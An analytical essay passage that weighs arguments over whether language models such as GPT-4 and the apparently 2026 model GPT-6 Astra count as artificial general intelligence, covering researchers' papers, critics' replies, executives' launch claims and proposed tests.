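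The best-known argument of this kind is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper that Microsoft researchers published in March 2023. Microsoft had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI, and its researchers could use GPT-4 months before the public. This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth* reports that several of them were sceptical at first. The mathematician Ronen Eldan compared earlier language models to his wife, a psychologist, who once convinced a mathematics professor that she was a mathematician by using a phrase she had learned from him. He expected anyone who talked to the models for long enough to discover that they only appeared to understand.

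GPT-4 had trained on so much text that a right answer to a familiar question would prove little, so the researchers invented tasks they thought nobody had written about. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The older ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail. Nobody had programmed it with the shapes of these objects or rules for stacking them.

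The other famous example is a drawing of a unicorn. The version of GPT-4 that the group tested worked only in text, but it could write code that produces pictures, so Bubeck asked for a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. The result was crude but recognisable, with an oval for a body and rectangles for legs. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from the internet, so the researchers deleted the code for the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. They then asked a new session of GPT-4 to add a horn, and it put one on the head.

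Bubeck thought this showed that the model understood what a unicorn was. The altered code was new, so the result is good evidence that GPT-4 had not just copied a drawing and could work out from coordinates which shape was the head. It is not evidence that GPT-4 could find a head in a photograph, and the public version did badly on simple tests of perception once it could accept images.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was most struck by a puzzle about a cat that one man moves while another is away. GPT-4 correctly worked out where each man would think the cat was. This is weaker evidence than the egg or unicorn examples, because the puzzle is a version of a well-known psychological test that probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data.

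According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), the researchers claimed that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in fields from mathematics to law without special prompting. They called it a step towards AGI rather than a complete AGI, and listed weaknesses including poor planning, no long-term memory and no ability to keep learning.

Critics objected to the paper's method and claims. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald, called it a public relations pitch presented as research, and pointed out that the group itself described its approach as subjective and informal. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in the Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), thought the paper reported interesting phenomena but made exaggerated claims about them. Outsiders also couldn't check the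 examples, because Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4 that it said was more powerful than the public one.

That last objection matters less now, since the public GPT-4's exam results showed similar breadth. The choice of examples is a more lasting problem. A model that managed only one unusual task in five would still produce about 20 successes in 100 attempts, which is enough to fill a paper. The egg and unicorn examples show that GPT-4 could sometimes do such tasks, but not how often. The group also set no standard that GPT-4 could have failed to meet. Bubeck and Lee said they had been unsure how to describe the model's behaviour, and chose the word "sparks" partly to capture other researchers' imagination.

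### The case for human-level intelligence

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a much bolder claim in the journal Nature. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their essay and several philosophers' objections to it. The argument has four main steps:

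1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. People have general intelligence, but no individual masters everything or avoids mistakes, so we can't require perfection or universal mastery of a machine.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines in the same way.
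4. Current models perform well, often at an expert's level, across many kinds of task.

Chen's group sorted the evidence for general intelligence into three levels, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen's group argued that the best models had reached the expert level, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

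The point about individual people rules out any definition that requires perfection, but it also makes the definition in the first step hard to apply. If general intelligence means being able to do almost all the tasks that at least one human can do, a surgeon who speaks no Finnish and has never studied law does not qualify. The surgeon qualifies only if the definition refers to what a typical person can do or could learn to do.

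The difference between what a system can already do and what it can learn to do matters for models. The surgeon could learn Finnish in a few years and remember it, whereas GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Human gaps in knowledge are a good reason to excuse similar gaps in a model, but a much weaker reason to excuse an inability to learn something and retain it.

Chen's group did answer a related objection, that models need far more training data than children do. They replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one. This addresses how long training takes, but not whether the learner keeps improving afterward.

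A better defence comes from David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, who compared models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can prevent someone from remembering earlier conversations. Duffy doesn't think this makes a person less generally intelligent, and most people would probably agree. But they wouldn't expect that person to learn a new profession over several months, so calling a model generally intelligent in this sense doesn't imply that it could learn one either.

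Notes may make up for part of the problem. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treats it as a detail whether a model's memory is inside the network or in a file of notes, and says that notes have worked far better than people expected two years ago. Tests lasting months could show how much notes can help.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the comparison with how we judge people. An enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible input would, in principle, produce perfect conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that they have a human brain and grew up as we did, which makes intelligence the best explanation. We lack this background for a machine, so Maudlin thinks it is reasonable, not biased, to draw a different conclusion from the same answers.

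Maudlin is right that the same exam result can be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a machine. Chollet made much the same point about skill at games. The lookup table shows less about actual models, because a complete one could never be built and a smaller one would fail on anything its makers had not anticipated. Good performance on truly unfamiliar tasks is therefore evidence that a model isn't just looking up stored answers, even if it doesn't prove that the model thinks as people do.

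Other objections to the essay are largely about what "general intelligence" means. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals in new situations. Chen's group agrees with him that today's models usually act only when a user sets them a task, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked.

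Daniel Story found that the essay treats bodies inconsistently. Chen's group define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If controlling one's movements counts as a cognitive task, a disembodied alien could be highly intelligent and still not meet their definition. They could avoid the problem by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as the Levels of AGI scale does, but that would also narrow their conclusion.

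### The reply

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that success on benchmarks is not the same as flexible competence. They argue that a benchmark isolates a skill from the complications of real life, and that developers have strong financial reasons to train for it. They cite medical tests in which models still answered correctly when essential information was missing, but gave unstable answers when the questions changed slightly.

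This is a disagreement about facts, and the evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Olympiad medals and correct answers to PhD-level questions may reflect training for the test. That can't explain solutions to research problems that had resisted mathematicians for a decade, because there were no answers to memorise. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on private games, in one of two harnesses, is also hard to explain by recall alone. However, Quattrociocchi and colleagues have the better case on long or messy work, because the best model on the Remote Labor Index matched professionals on only about one project in six.

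Their own economic evidence is less convincing. It includes 2023 studies of which work tasks AI could do, and a forecast that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The 2023 studies provide little evidence about the models of 2026. Economic effects are also a poor measure of generality, since companies may be slow to adopt a very general system, and a narrow system can transform an industry.

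They also argue that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of various news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was limited or mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while models still tended to give a firm answer.

Chen's group had already answered complaints about invented facts by pointing out that people have false memories and often state them with confidence. A Daily Nous commenter objected that a professor could at least say roughly where their knowledge was shaky. This difference affects how far one can rely on an answer, but it may be shrinking. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's rate of invented answers was 4.2% in OpenAI's tests, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 51% in Artificial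 Analysis' tests, down from 92%. The tests evidently measure different things, but both show improvement.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen's group and others of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that some people later weakened it to mean good benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

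Legg and Hutter's definition, one of the older ones they cite, supports only part of their argument. By this definition, any set of benchmarks is far too small to measure intelligence. But the formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, so an agent that reasons like a person can get the same score as one that works completely differently. Anyone who accepts this definition as the original standard can't also object to judging intelligence by behaviour.

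If models became as reliable as people on months-long jobs, the argument about benchmarks would largely disappear, but Maudlin's objection would remain because it applies even to a machine that never makes mistakes.

### The statements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the arrival of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left others to decide. In a Stratechery interview recorded before the announcement, he was less specific, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise as AGI, but the idea had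 turned out to be "blurry".

OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and there is little sign that Astra meets this definition. Astra passed only about a third of the projects on Agents' Last Exam outright, and its score of 59.3% includes credit for partly finished ones. In October, OpenAI's coding agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them.

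OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, quoted by Information Age, asked which humans this meant, at what tasks and with which tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting it was "sort of" here.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived with Astra. He had said much the same in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, adding that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). This definition is odd, since a company can succeed through luck or one good product, but someone could check whether an AI had met it. Roytburg (2026),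 in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post didn't mention this definition. An analyst told Roytburg that the idea would remain hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, had built such a company.

Both men have a financial interest in the claim. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. That doesn't make them wrong, but it matters because neither named a test, so their listeners have only their judgement to go on.

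The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the prospect of AGI should raise real interest rates by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Astra barely moved them, and earlier research found that long-term US government bond yields had on average fallen slightly around major model releases. This suggests that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but they could believe that a model is general and still expect it to spread slowly.

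Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right. Astra still fails many HumanSightBench questions that ordinary adults can answer, though nobody tested eight-year-olds on them. Chen's group could accept this result and still call Astra generally intelligent, because their definition allows for gaps in ability.

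### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with tests for general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society, which is connected with a conference and a journal on AGI, started from the fact that no such test is generally accepted.

Its comparison shows how much evidence is missing. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game, Turing's conversation test, and for the Lovelace Test, which tests whether a system can create something its designers cannot explain. Other proposed tests involve abilities that nobody had directly evaluated in Astra. Several of the older proposals are practical. In the Coffee Test, for example, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which requires a body as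 well as a model.

Anyone who defines general intelligence by one of these tests has no grounds yet for saying that Astra has it, because the results are missing. Missing results don't show that Astra failed, and some of these tests may be poor ones.

The available scores are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several steps and applications. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, the same as its predecessor, even though OpenAI called Astra a generational leap.

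The society also warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The result doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof alone.

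### Doubting that there is a line

Everyone in this dispute so far assumes that people have general intelligence, which lets them ask how close a machine has come to it. Chen's group state this assumption openly. They call the view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this step matters most and doubts that Turing would have taken it. Turing's precise idea of universality applied to computation. A universal machine can carry out any procedure that any other computing machine can, given a description of that machine. The idea may not extend to intelligence, though it is easy to picture a line with narrow programs at one end and a universal human mind at the other.

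Easwaran suggests that Turing would more naturally have thought of intelligence as behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances. Speed would be part of that. A universal machine that imitates a faster one produces the same results, but usually much more slowly, so it could be much less intelligent even though it can do everything in principle.

If Easwaran is right, it makes more sense to ask which circumstances a system suits than whether it has become general. Astra's results fit this view well, since it has solved nearly all the problems on a test of advanced mathematics but often can't count coloured rings. Still, someone who doubts that there is a point at which a system becomes general can compare how broad different systems are. GPT-4 could handle far more kinds of task than Stockfish, whether or not people are general in any absolute sense.

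### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by demanding something harder whenever a model meets the old standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this charge against Marcus, who had criticised Huang for offering "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus helped to write the 2025 definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, yet he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

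Marcus did not invent a new standard after seeing the model, since he and Brundage agreed on the tasks in December 2024, almost two years before Astra and ten months before the 2025 definition appeared. But he did choose the more demanding of two standards he already supported. Few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay, so failing to write one would not show that a model falls short of a well-educated adult. The 2025 definition would have been a fairer standard.

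Critics can replace a test without moving the goalposts. Philosophers objected to conversation as proof of intelligence long before GPT-4.5 fooled most of its judges, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a much simpler program, Eugene Goostman, had reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. If a simple program can pass, the test was always too easy. ARC Prize didn't move the goalposts either when it declined to call Astra AGI, because it kept to the position it had taken at launch. The accusation is much fairer when someone accepts a test in advance, sees a model pass it legitimately, and then finds fault with it.

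Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that people who announce AGI have moved the goalposts closer. Huang is a good example. In March he said AGI had already been achieved, using a billion-dollar company as the standard. In September he announced its arrival again with a new model, but gave no standard.
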